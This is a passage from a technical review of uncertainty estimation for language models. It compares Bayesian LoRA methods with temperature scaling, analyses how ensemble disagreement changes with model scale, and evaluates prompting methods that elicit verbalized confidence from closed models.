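The number of training steps complicates this conclusion. All the adapters trained for 5,000 steps of four examples, so they went through the smallest set 125 times and the largest about twice. Part of the benefit on small sets may therefore come from undoing the effects of excessive training, which stopping earlier might also have prevented. Stopping at the point of best accuracy was not enough in Yang and colleagues' validation experiment, where the ordinary adapter still had an NLL of 2.75 on Winogrande-small.

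The bottom row is a more serious problem for the posterior methods. With 160 or 640 examples, every method scored worse on NLL than assigning the same confidence to every answer. With 2,558 or more, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and ScalaBL all scored better, so their confidence must have carried some information about which answers were right. Their confidence might have ranked answers usefully with less data too, since NLL also penalises the overconfidence that remained. The benchmark reports accuracy, ECE, NLL and Brier score but not AUROC, so its results can't show whether it did.

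The smallest model gives an extreme example of good calibration without useful knowledge. After training on 640 examples, Qwen3-0.6B with BLoB had an ECE of 0.016, compared with 0.401 for the ordinary adapter. But its accuracy was only 50.1%, compared with 57% for the ordinary adapter, and its NLL was 0.694. Both BLoB scores are almost exactly those of a coin flip. BLoB's penalty for departing from the prior had apparently kept this model from learning the task.

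### Do the usual datasets test anything?

Samplawski and colleagues object that fine-tuning barely changes accuracy on most of the datasets in this literature. On ARC-Challenge, the 8B model's accuracy was 0.912 before fine-tuning and 0.918 after. (Another table in the same paper gives 0.912 after fine-tuning, which would mean no gain.) Gains were similarly small on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. If the model learns almost nothing from fine-tuning, there is little new knowledge to be uncertain about, and fitting a posterior becomes a compute-intensive way to recalibrate the model.

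Models also have less calibration error to correct as they get better. On ARC-Challenge, the ordinary adapter's ECE fell from 0.363 for the 0.6B model to 0.057 for the 14B model, while BLoB's fell from 0.045 to 0.034. BLoB still cut the 14B model's ECE from 0.201 to 0.098 on Winogrande-small, where fine-tuning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 51% to 76%.

The benchmark therefore adds tasks on which fine-tuning makes a large difference. In SymbolicRegressionQA, the model sees the graph of a function and picks its formula from four options. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67% to 97%. With 10,000 training examples, the ordinary adapter was already well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.016, and BLoB lowered this only to 0.011. MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, had 1,465 training examples, and accuracy was about 50% before and after fine-tuning. There the ordinary adapter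 had an NLL of 4.76, compared with 1.22 for BLoB and 1.07 for ScalaBL. Calibration improved most where the model was often wrong and had few training examples, whether or not fine-tuning raised its accuracy.

The results also raise doubts about one argument for putting the posterior on the adapter, which is that pretrained models start out well calibrated and fine-tuning makes them overconfident. The 8B model was already badly overconfident before fine-tuning. It got about half of the Winogrande questions right and had an NLL of 1.66, more than twice what it would have had by giving both answers equal probability.

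### Temperature scaling and the need for labels

Temperature scaling did about as well as the best posterior methods in most of these comparisons. On OpenBookQA, with 500 labelled validation questions, it reduced the 8B model's ECE from 0.056 to 0.033 and its NLL from 0.350 to 0.221. BLoB reached an ECE of 0.033 and an NLL of 0.217. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling with 299 labelled questions reached an ECE of 0.028, slightly better than BLoB's 0.030.

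Defenders of posterior methods can reply that Laplace-LoRA, unlike temperature scaling, doesn't need labelled questions that the model did not train on. Yang and colleagues consider this especially valuable when data are scarce. In the Winogrande comparison, Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 labelled questions, which anyone who had them would use for training. In one case, the adapter they were correcting had been trained on only 160.

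However, fitting a single number requires far fewer labels, and holding some labels back from training may lower accuracy only slightly. When Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data, the ordinary adapter's accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points and rose slightly on two of the six datasets.

A posterior fitted without held-out labels can also be badly calibrated. In the benchmark, Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Challenge had an ECE of 0.429 for the 8B model, compared with 0.079 for the ordinary adapter it started from. Its accuracy was 88%, so it must have been underconfident, with an average confidence of about 45%. The ECE rose steadily with model size, from 0.057 at 0.6B to 0.457 at 14B. A possible cause is that the Gaussian widens as the adapter becomes more certain of its training answers, and here it may have become too wide. A developer would have needed held-out labels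 to distinguish this case from the successful ones.

### Unfamiliar questions and noisy images

In one test, temperature scaling did as well as the best posterior method on unfamiliar questions. Samplawski and colleagues trained adapters and fitted the temperature on OpenBookQA, then tested on five MMLU subjects. For the 0.6B model, ECE averaged 0.31 over the five subjects for the ordinary adapter, 0.26 for the ensemble, 0.22 for Laplace-LoRA, and 0.14 for both BLoB and temperature scaling. Posterior methods might have been expected to do better than temperature scaling, because a temperature fitted on one kind of question may not suit another.

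They also fine-tuned the 8B image-reading model on SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. They then added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, the ordinary adapter's predictive entropy stayed low on the questions it got wrong. The entropy was much higher with BLoB, ScalaBL, Training-Free Bayesianization and Laplace-LoRA, so these methods gave more warning of errors.

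But temperature scaling was again competitive, which suggests that the test mostly measured how much each method lowers confidence overall. The result covers only wrong answers, so a method that raised entropy equally on right and wrong answers would look just as good without helping anyone decide which images to check. Also, predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that the noise affected posterior disagreement.

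### Choosing which examples to label

A more natural use of disagreement is active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which examples to label next. Samplawski and colleagues simulated this on SymbolicRegressionQA. They trained the 8B image-reading model on ten random questions, scored 1,000 others for uncertainty, and added the ten with the highest scores to the training set. They then trained a new adapter from scratch and repeated the process. Posterior methods scored questions by mutual information, and single-model methods used predictive entropy.

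All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the single-model methods, including temperature scaling. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that the tiny training sets gave Laplace-LoRA a poor estimate of the curvature. ScalaBL did best, and the ensemble and Training-Free Bayesianization also did well. BLoB did no better than dropout, although it is one of the best methods on the usual tests.

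They see this as the clearest case for Bayesian adapters. It is hard to tell how much the choice of questions contributed, because the methods differed in how they selected questions and how they learned from them. On Winogrande, most posterior methods have a much lower NLL with small training sets even when all methods train on the same examples. Running each method with randomly chosen questions would separate the two effects.

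### What the extra predictions cost

With ten samples per question, the sampling methods in the benchmark were all much slower than an ordinary adapter, and none was clearly best. They used no more memory than the adapter because they process the samples one after another. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated runs but was still slower than an ordinary adapter, and its memory use grew steeply with model size. Yang and colleagues measured only 1–5% extra memory, but they measured it during fine-tuning and the collection of curvature factors, whereas the benchmark measured it during prediction. Temperature scaling adds almost no time or memory to a single run.

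### Errors that every posterior sample shares

A posterior covers only the models that its architecture and frozen weights allow. If none of them matches the truth, statisticians call the family misspecified. More data then narrows the posterior around the best available model, but the gap between that model and the truth remains.

Suppose every model in a family must give the same probability of "yes" to all questions, and the answer to half of the questions is yes. After 10,000 examples, the posterior for that probability is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The mutual information, which measures disagreement among posterior samples, is about 0.00007 bits. The model is perfectly calibrated, because it gives "yes" a probability of 50% and half of the answers are yes. But it is missing one full bit of information about every answer, and the disagreement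 among posterior samples doesn't measure this gap.

Real language models are less limited, but they have finite capacity. In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how much of their missing knowledge an ensemble can reveal. They start from the loss on the next token. Some of this loss, *E*, would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible, and they divide it in two:

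$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{reducible loss}} \;=\; \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}}_{\text{visible as disagreement}} \;+\; \underbrace{L_{\text{pool}} - E}_{\text{shared by all members}}$$

*L̄* is the average loss of the ensemble's members, and *L*<sub>pool</sub> is the loss of their combined prediction. The visible part of the reducible loss is the spread, which measures how much the members disagree. Treating all reducible loss as missing knowledge requires the models to be well calibrated. This assumption seems reasonable on average, because a simple recalibration of 45 public models reduced the loss by less than 0.34%.

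Their figures for a small model that predicts text one byte at a time illustrate this split. The model had 2.8 million parameters and an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte. Their estimate of *E* is 0.593, which leaves 0.949 bits of reducible loss. Combining two independently trained copies lowered the loss by 0.030 bits. Doubling this, to correct for having only two members, gives a spread of about 0.061 bits. Disagreement between the copies therefore accounted for about 6% of the reducible loss, and the other 94% was error they shared.

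Most of these ensembles consist of models trained separately from the start, so they are unusually diverse compared with those the adapter methods produce. But the measurements use next-token loss rather than graded answers, and that loss averages over every token in a passage, including many that have no bearing on whether a particular answer is right. The shared part of the loss on web text could be large even if the models disagreed on most of the factual questions they got wrong, or the reverse could be true.

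### Disagreement in larger models

To find out how the two parts change with size, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made 72 comparisons between public models, including the Pythia, DataDecide, Delphi and Qwen families, on web text from August 2026. The spread fell as a power of the number of parameters, *N*:

$$\text{spread} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.12 \text{ to } 0.20$$

A model ten times larger would have 24% to 37% less disagreement. The part of the error that the models share fell faster with size, with exponents of about 0.24 to 0.33. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, a web corpus, a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 31% and the shared error by 42%. As models grow, disagreement therefore shrinks but accounts for a larger share of the error.

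The size of that share and how quickly it grows depend on *E*, which nobody can measure directly. For some plausible values of *E*, the growth is small. The decline in the spread is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on *E*.

Disagreement also varied with the kind of text, and could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text. Within ordinary text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked whether disagreement was greatest where the model fell furthest short of a much larger or stronger model, which they used as a stand-in for the truth. For the larger public models, disagreement ranked passages by this shortfall better than the entropy of a single model did. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement carries information a single prediction lacks, although the check would miss errors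 that the reference model shares.

In byte-level models, the spread between training runs changed little with more data once training had passed 25 bytes of text per parameter. A true posterior would keep narrowing as data was added, so the variation between runs doesn't behave like one in this respect.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives a less reassuring account of why disagreement falls with size. He starts from an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. The four invented posterior samples for the Kežmarok question gave "Poprad" probabilities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.05, with a mutual information of 0.62 bits. If we average the first two and the last two, the resulting pair of models gives 0.525 and 0.475, and the mutual information between them is only 0.002 bits. The disagreement is still there, but it is now inside each pair. Kirsch expresses this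 with the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I_{\text{all models}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + I_{\text{within groups}}$$

As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between groups falls toward zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. He suggests that a wide neural network may behave like such a group, because its layers average over many internal units. Several large networks could then agree closely even though each contains conflicting evidence. This is consistent with a related theoretical result that, under certain training conditions, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their random starting point.

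Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on photographs of objects and animals, then showed them pictures of house numbers. Grouping the classifiers into larger sub-ensembles made the disagreement between groups collapse on the unfamiliar pictures, and mutual information, which measures that disagreement, gradually became worse at separating them from familiar ones. In another experiment, wider networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less than narrow ones at about the same accuracy. Yet their disagreement separated digits from pictures of clothing slightly better, even though the average scores for the two were closer together. Disagreement can therefore fall without becoming worse at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

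Kirsch also split large networks into diverse sub-models and recovered some of the lost disagreement, which supports his explanation. He acknowledges that other explanations could account for the results. His experiments used small networks and image classifiers, not language models.

Both papers find that larger models disagree less, but they differ on what that means. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that larger models also have less missing knowledge, so some decline is desirable. Kirsch argues that averaging can hide epistemic uncertainty that is still present. In the Kežmarok example, the averaged pairs still have a predictive entropy of 1 bit, but almost all of it now counts as aleatoric, so someone deciding whether more data would help would draw the wrong conclusion. For language models, the measured decline is gradual. The range of exponents implies that a hundredfold increase in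 size would leave 40% to 58% of the disagreement.

### What shared training removes

Adapter posteriors start from a single pretrained model, so they lack most of the variety of separately trained ones. To measure the effect of shared training, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained byte-level models with up to 170 million parameters. They copied each one partway through and continued training the copy on the same remaining data in a different order. If *b* is the amount of training before the split and *T* is the total,

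$$\text{share of disagreement lost} \approx 0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

By the formula, two copies of a model that split halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between independently trained models, and copies that split with a tenth of the training left lose about 82%. The formula must fail near the end of training, because it gives a loss of 86% for copies that share all their training, which are identical and so lose 100%. It is also based on only one pair of runs for each combination of model size and splitting point. At the latest splitting point, larger models tended to keep more of the disagreement (38% in the largest, against 25% in the second smallest), so models with billions of parameters might lose less.

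Adapters disagree with each other even less than fully trained copies do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze models that had completed 62.5% of their training and trained two adapters on the remaining data. The adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as fully trained copies from the same starting point, and only about 9% to 18% as much as independent models. Even when the rank was raised to half the model's width, the adapters disagreed less than half as much as the fully trained copies. The adapters also used a different optimisation setup from the full copies, so their restricted form may not be the only cause.

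These adapters continued the original training, whereas adapters in practice usually learn a new task from a small dataset. Adapters can disagree about more on a new task, and a posterior over the adapter could still describe that part of the uncertainty well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite other researchers who found LoRA ensembles diverse and well calibrated in classification, though those researchers compared them with other models that shared a pretrained starting point. Adapters can't recover the disagreement that separate pretraining would have produced, for example about a town's river that one training run learned correctly and another didn't.

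Rewarding the members of an ensemble for disagreeing does not solve the problem of shared errors. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained members with such a reward, the spread of their predictions rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the members' individual predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit to the combined prediction. Most of the added disagreement came from making the members worse, and it revealed almost nothing about the errors they shared.

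## Asking a closed model how confident it is

A user without access to the weights can ask the model to state its confidence as a number or phrase in its ordinary output. The user first writes a prompt that requests the confidence, and most of the decisions are made at this step. The user then extracts the confidence from the reply and converts it to a score from 0 to 1. If graded answers are available, the user can correct the score with temperature or Platt scaling.

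### Where the method came from

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to give a confidence, which they called "verbalized probability", with each answer to elementary mathematics problems. The problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it could not succeed just by imitating human expressions of doubt. Its confidence was reasonably well calibrated even on kinds of problem it was not trained on.

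In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the reply "True". The judgments improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts at the question. A user without access to token probabilities can't compute P(True) directly, but can ask the model the same question and request a probability as a number.

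*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that commercial chat models could state fairly well-calibrated confidence without special training for it. The paper compared many of the prompts below on TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The models it tested, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, are now old, so the results are more useful for comparing prompts than for predicting what a current model will do.

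### With the answer or afterwards

The simplest prompt requests both at once:

> Answer the question in a few words. On the next line, give the chance that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100.

Alternatively, the user can request only the answer, then follow up in the same conversation:

> How likely is it that your answer is correct? Reply with a whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.

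Asking for the confidence in a follow-up message prevents that request from influencing the answer, and developers can add the follow-up to an application without changing its existing prompt. But it requires a second request, and it did not improve calibration in Tian and colleagues' tests. When ChatGPT gave a single answer, its expected calibration error was 0.07 on TriviaQA and 0.23 on SciQ if it stated its confidence in the same reply, and 0.13 and 0.34 if it did so in a follow-up. Tian and colleagues don't explain the difference.

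### A number or a phrase

A percentage and a number from 0 to 1 carry the same information, but software can mistake one for the other. A reply of "1" means certainty on the 0-to-1 scale but only 1% confidence as a percentage. The prompt should therefore state the range and what each end means.

Phrases avoid numbers, which language models have long had trouble representing:

> Answer the question, then pick the phrase that best describes how likely your answer is to be correct: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely, or almost no chance.

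The user must then decide what probability each phrase stands for. Tian and colleagues tried the average interpretation of 123 people in a social-media survey, and also the model's actual accuracy on graded questions where it had chosen that phrase. For ChatGPT on SciQ, ECE was 0.17 with the survey values and 0.06 with the values fitted to its accuracy, compared with 0.23 when the model gave a number instead. But the fitted values rely on graded answers, which can also be used to correct the numbers, and temperature scaling lowered the numbers' ECE to 0.08. The numbers were also slightly better than either set of phrases for deciding which answers to accept. Asking for a number is usually more practical, since it needs no table of meanings.

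### Reasoning before the number

> Work through the question step by step. Then write your answer on one line and its chance of being correct, from 0 to 100, on the next.

Reasoning is meant to give the model a chance to run into difficulties before it states its confidence. Tian and colleagues found that it didn't noticeably improve calibration on their factual questions. On other tasks the improvement can look large. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and reasoning cut its ECE from 75% to 5%. But its AUROC only rose from 0.54 to 0.55, so its confidence was still almost no use for finding the errors. ECE fell because reasoning raised accuracy to 95%, which happened to match the high confidence the model gave on almost every question.

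Many current models reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested two models on text classification with this reasoning switched on and off. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.66 for Qwen3-32B and rose from 0.69 to 0.71 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

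### Several candidates in one reply

> Give your four best answers to the question, one per line, each followed by its chance of being correct.

A user can ask the model for several candidate answers, each with a probability, and keep the one with the highest probability. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong. For ChatGPT on SciQ, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.23 with one candidate to 0.13 with two and 0.07 with four. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.02 with one candidate to 0.04 with four.

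Asking for a list can also make the answers worse. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, asked small open models for five candidate answers at once to each GSM8K problem. Accuracy fell from 76% to 59% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 53% to 7% for Mistral-7B. But on an easier set of arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 78% to 83%. Anyone who adopts this prompt should therefore remeasure accuracy as well as calibration.

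A related method is to ask the model for several probabilities for one claim. To reduce crowding at the ends of the scale, Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, had models give five estimates with a weight for each, then took the weighted average. Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The share of probabilities at the extremes fell in all of them, by 7 to 39 percentage points. But the averages usually also responded less to new information, by up to 14 points. Jhang measured how probabilities changed after the model read an extra sentence, not whether answers were correct, so the less extreme probabilities were not necessarily better.

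### Rating a supplied answer

The user can also present an answer in a new conversation without indicating where it came from:

> Question: Which river runs through Kežmarok? Proposed answer: the Hornád. How likely is the proposed answer to be correct? Reply with a whole number from 0 to 100.

This is meant to stop the model from defending an answer simply because it has just given it. It also works for answers from a database, a person or another model, as in Afrin and Shihab's experiments.

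However, presenting an answer to a model can make it more inclined to accept that answer. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about a certain actor might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. These probabilities can't both be right, because he was born in only one year and they add up to 120%. A high rating for one supplied answer is therefore weak evidence for that answer until the user knows how the model rates the alternatives.

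### Reading hedges with a second model

Instead of requesting a confidence, the user can let the model answer normally and have a second model judge how confident the reply sounds:

> Here are a question and a reply. Going only by the wording, how sure does the reply sound, from 0 to 100? Ignore whether the answer is right.

A second model can rate how confident a reply would sound to a reader, including replies the user has already stored. But the second model's own knowledge of the answer may affect its rating. Replacing the answer with a placeholder, as in "I think it's [answer], but I'm not certain", prevents this. A plain reply such as "The Poprad" contains no hedge, so on short questions most answers may get the same high score. Readers also interpret words like "probably" differently, so it helps to compare some of the second model's ratings with people's.

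### Asking for caution or boldness

If a model's confidence is too high, one can simply tell it to be more careful:

> Mistakes are costly here. Be very sparing with high confidence, and rate most of your answers low.

Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how confident it was in its answers to questions that involve counting objects. With a neutral prompt, the model gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only half the time. When told to be very cautious, it was right about 90% of the time on answers it gave with 100% confidence, and about 10% of the time on those it gave with 10% confidence.

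Their method, SteerConf, asks each question with five prompts, from very cautious through neutral to very confident. Its premise is that a confidence that hardly moves under pressure in either direction is more trustworthy than one that follows the instructions. If *μ* is the average of the five confidences, *σ* their standard deviation and *a* the share of replies that give the most common answer, the combined score is

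$$c = \mu \times a \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose the five confidences are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and four of the five replies name the Poprad. The average is 0.72, the agreement is 0.8 and the last factor is 0.81, so the combined score is 0.46.

When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, SteerConf reduced its average ECE across seven sets of questions from 10.7% to 7.2% and raised its average AUROC from 0.66 to 0.81. SteerConf used five replies and the baseline used one, so some of the gain may come from asking more often. A fairer comparison, on five of the sets, is with asking GPT-3.5 the same question five times and combining the replies. That gave an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.75 for SteerConf. The difference was larger for Llama 3, at 0.65 compared with 0.75 for SteerConf.

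The formula can only lower the average confidence, because neither of the other factors can exceed 1. This helps when a model is overconfident, but it can worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. On a set of ethics questions, Llama 3's ECE rose from 7.8% to 13.6%.

Mild instructions may not have the intended effect. Telling GPT-3.5 to be very cautious lowered its average confidence by 15 to 26 points, but the mildly confident prompt also lowered it slightly on all seven sets. This may be because that prompt, like the cautious ones, included a warning that the model was making important decisions.

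SteerConf also uses the combined score to choose which of the five answers to return, but this works less well. It reduced GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%, whereas returning the most common answer raised it to 66.8% with almost the same ECE. Xu and colleagues found a larger loss with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where SteerConf's accuracy was 79%, compared with 90% for a method that averaged the confidences from the same five replies. Someone using steering prompts should probably keep the score but choose the answer by majority vote.

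Users with graded examples can instead learn how much each prompt shifts the model's stated confidence. Xu and colleagues use a form of Platt scaling with a separate shift for each of the five prompts. They add up the corrected confidences for each answer and reserve some probability for the possibility that all the answers are wrong. After a final round of Platt scaling, ECE on GSM8K was 0.028, compared with 0.047 for SteerConf, which used no graded examples.

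### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct a model's stated confidence for suggestibility. Their method asks the model for its answer and a list of plausible alternatives, then has it rate its confidence in each one in a separate conversation. If the ratings add up to more than 1, the method divides each by the total.

Suppose a model reports confidence of 0.9 in the Poprad, 0.6 in the Hornád and 0.3 in the Váh. Only one of them can be the answer, but the ratings sum to 1.8. Dividing each rating by 1.8 gives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. This correction is right if the model has inflated its confidence in every answer by the same factor. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume this is roughly true for closely related claims.

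Each candidate must be rated in a separate conversation. A model that sees all the candidates together can adjust its ratings to add up to 100%, which would hide the inconsistency that the method relies on.

If the ratings sum to less than 1, the method does not rescale them. Dividing ratings of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 by their total of 0.6, for example, would raise the first to 0.67, even though the right answer may be missing from the list.

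Rivals also need to be real alternatives. If the list includes "the Poprad River" and the model gives it 0.9, counting it would bring the total to 2.7 and reduce the Poprad to 0.33. The method therefore gives each rival a weight *w*<sub>*k*</sub> between 0 and 1. Writing *c*<sub>0</sub> for the rating of the main answer and *c*<sub>*k*</sub> for those of the rivals,

$$\hat c_0 = \frac{c_0}{\max\left(1,\; c_0 + \sum_k w_k\, c_k\right)}$$

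The weights come from a small language model that predicts whether one statement implies or contradicts another. A rival answer that doesn't contradict the main answer gets a weight near zero, and two wordings of the same rival answer count about half each. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, removing the weights raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.17 to 0.36.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea behind the method by having Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The ratings' total tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong, as one would expect if the model accepts suggestions more readily when it lacks knowledge. But many questions it got right also had totals above 1.

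The most relevant results for closed models come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. The normalised scores in the table use only text. The full method, DINCO, averages the normalised confidence with sampling agreement, the share of repeated replies that give the same answer.

| Score | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
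|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) for one answer | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Ten candidates in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Normalised over rivals | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| DINCO | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| Sampling agreement alone | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |

Normalising removed much of the overconfidence but ranked answers slightly worse than P(True) did. Sampling agreement ranked them much better. When token probabilities were available, normalising improved ranking for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, raising AUROC from 0.82 to 0.85, so part of the problem may be that ratings given in text are too coarse.

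Normalising can't help when the model rates a false answer high and the alternatives low. If it gives a common misconception 0.95 and two alternatives 0.03 and 0.02, the ratings already add up to 1, so normalising leaves them unchanged.

### Round numbers and the response scale

Models rarely use most of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. Adding randomness to the replies barely helped, as 88% of GPT-5.2's numbers were still multiples of five at a temperature of 1.

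Dai and Wang recommend asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. To measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, they used a ratio from psychology in which 1 is ideal. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio for all seven models in this comparison, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Scales from 0 to 5 and from 0 to 10 generally did worse than 0–20.

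The scale may not matter this much. The ratio depends on splitting the scores into high and low at a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. On a 0–10 scale, a reply of 9 becomes exactly 0.9 and counts as low, while on a 0–20 scale a 19 counts as high, so some of the difference may come from where the threshold falls. The measured gain in calibration also depends on how the answers are binned. On general-knowledge questions, the shorter scale reduced GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each bin held the same number of answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared 0–100 with 0–9 and found almost no difference in how well confidence selected answers to accept. A 0–20 scale is easy to try, but a developer should test it on graded answers before expecting a gain.

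Unusual scales work worse. When Dai and Wang told models that 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models still clustered near the top, and the ratio for GPT-5.2 fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies were clearly out of range, compared with none on 0–100. Changing the persona made little difference, and asking GPT-5.2 to answer as a well-calibrated forecaster had almost no effect.

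### Sparse scores and digit probabilities

When a model reports only a few distinct confidence scores, an application has few thresholds to choose from. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave exactly 95%. After the least confident 23.6% of answers were rejected, the rest were 97.9% accurate. A developer who needed 98% would have to use the next threshold, which rejected 39.7% of answers.

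Sparse scores can also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues measure the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. A method with few distinct scores gives only a few points on this curve, and researchers often join them with straight lines. Suppose 70% of answers share the highest confidence. Once only these remain, rejecting some at random doesn't change the accuracy of the rest on average. But by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer is rejected, so a straight line to that point makes accuracy seem to rise.

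Drawing the curve with steps instead of straight lines lowered the area under it for Qwen3-32B's stated confidence from 0.758 to 0.713, averaged over four classification tasks. Agreement among four repeated replies can take even fewer values, and its area fell from 0.808 to 0.683, which moved it from best to worst of the five methods. Readers of a published comparison should therefore check how ties were handled.

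If the interface returns token probabilities, there is a cheap way to make the scores finer. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over these alternatives:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the model gives the tens digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, which contributes 88. Suppose it also gives the units digit a 70% chance of being 5, 20% of being 0 and 10% of being 8, which contributes 4.3. The confidence is then 92.3% instead of 95%. This is approximate because the interface returns the probabilities for the units digit only after a 9, and they might differ after an 8. The method also requires the model to write each digit as a separate token. Since the formula covers only two digits, a reply of 100 needs separate handling.

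On the film reviews, this raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and a developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. Over the four tasks, the area under the curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, which matched averaging four separate stated confidences at about a quarter of the cost. But AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE stayed at about 0.23. Digit weighting therefore mainly breaks ties and does little to reduce overconfidence. It is also unavailable for the models that return only text. With those, a developer can average several replies or accept the ties.

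### Unreadable replies and new model versions

Some replies contain no usable number. In Dai and Wang's pilot tests, about 8% gave a decimal or a range such as "85–90" until the prompt specified a whole number. A fixed last line, such as "Confidence: 85", lets simple pattern matching find the score. Replies with reasoning are harder to parse because they may contain other numbers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) used pattern matching for direct answers and a second model, GPT-4o, to extract the confidence from replies with reasoning.

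Dai and Wang excluded replies that broke the required format, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin excluded 86 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer. An application must handle every question, so it could ask once more and, if that fails, treat the answer as low-confidence and send it to a person. Its developers should count these cases separately so that they don't mistake a formatting problem for real doubt.

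The same confidence score can also mean something different when the model changes. Tian and colleagues found that the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.20 on SciQ between the first and second versions of Claude, but rose from 0.05 to 0.07 on TriviaQA. Models also differ in the scores they give most often. A rule that accepts only scores above 90 would accept GPT-5.2's most common reply, 95, but reject Llama 4 Maverick's, 90, which makes up 36% of its replies. Developers should therefore record the exact model version, prompt and scale with each score. When any of these changes, they need to test the scores on graded answers again and, if necessary, fit a new correction and threshold.

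## How well stated confidence tracks error

The confidence a model states in its reply is useful only if it is lower when the answer is wrong. Researchers have been testing whether this holds since 2022, and two of the best-known early papers seemed to disagree.

### Two early results

Tian and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with about half the ECE. But the token probabilities were a weakened baseline. They tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, and Tian and colleagues found that further training as a chat assistant generally made their calibration worse in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

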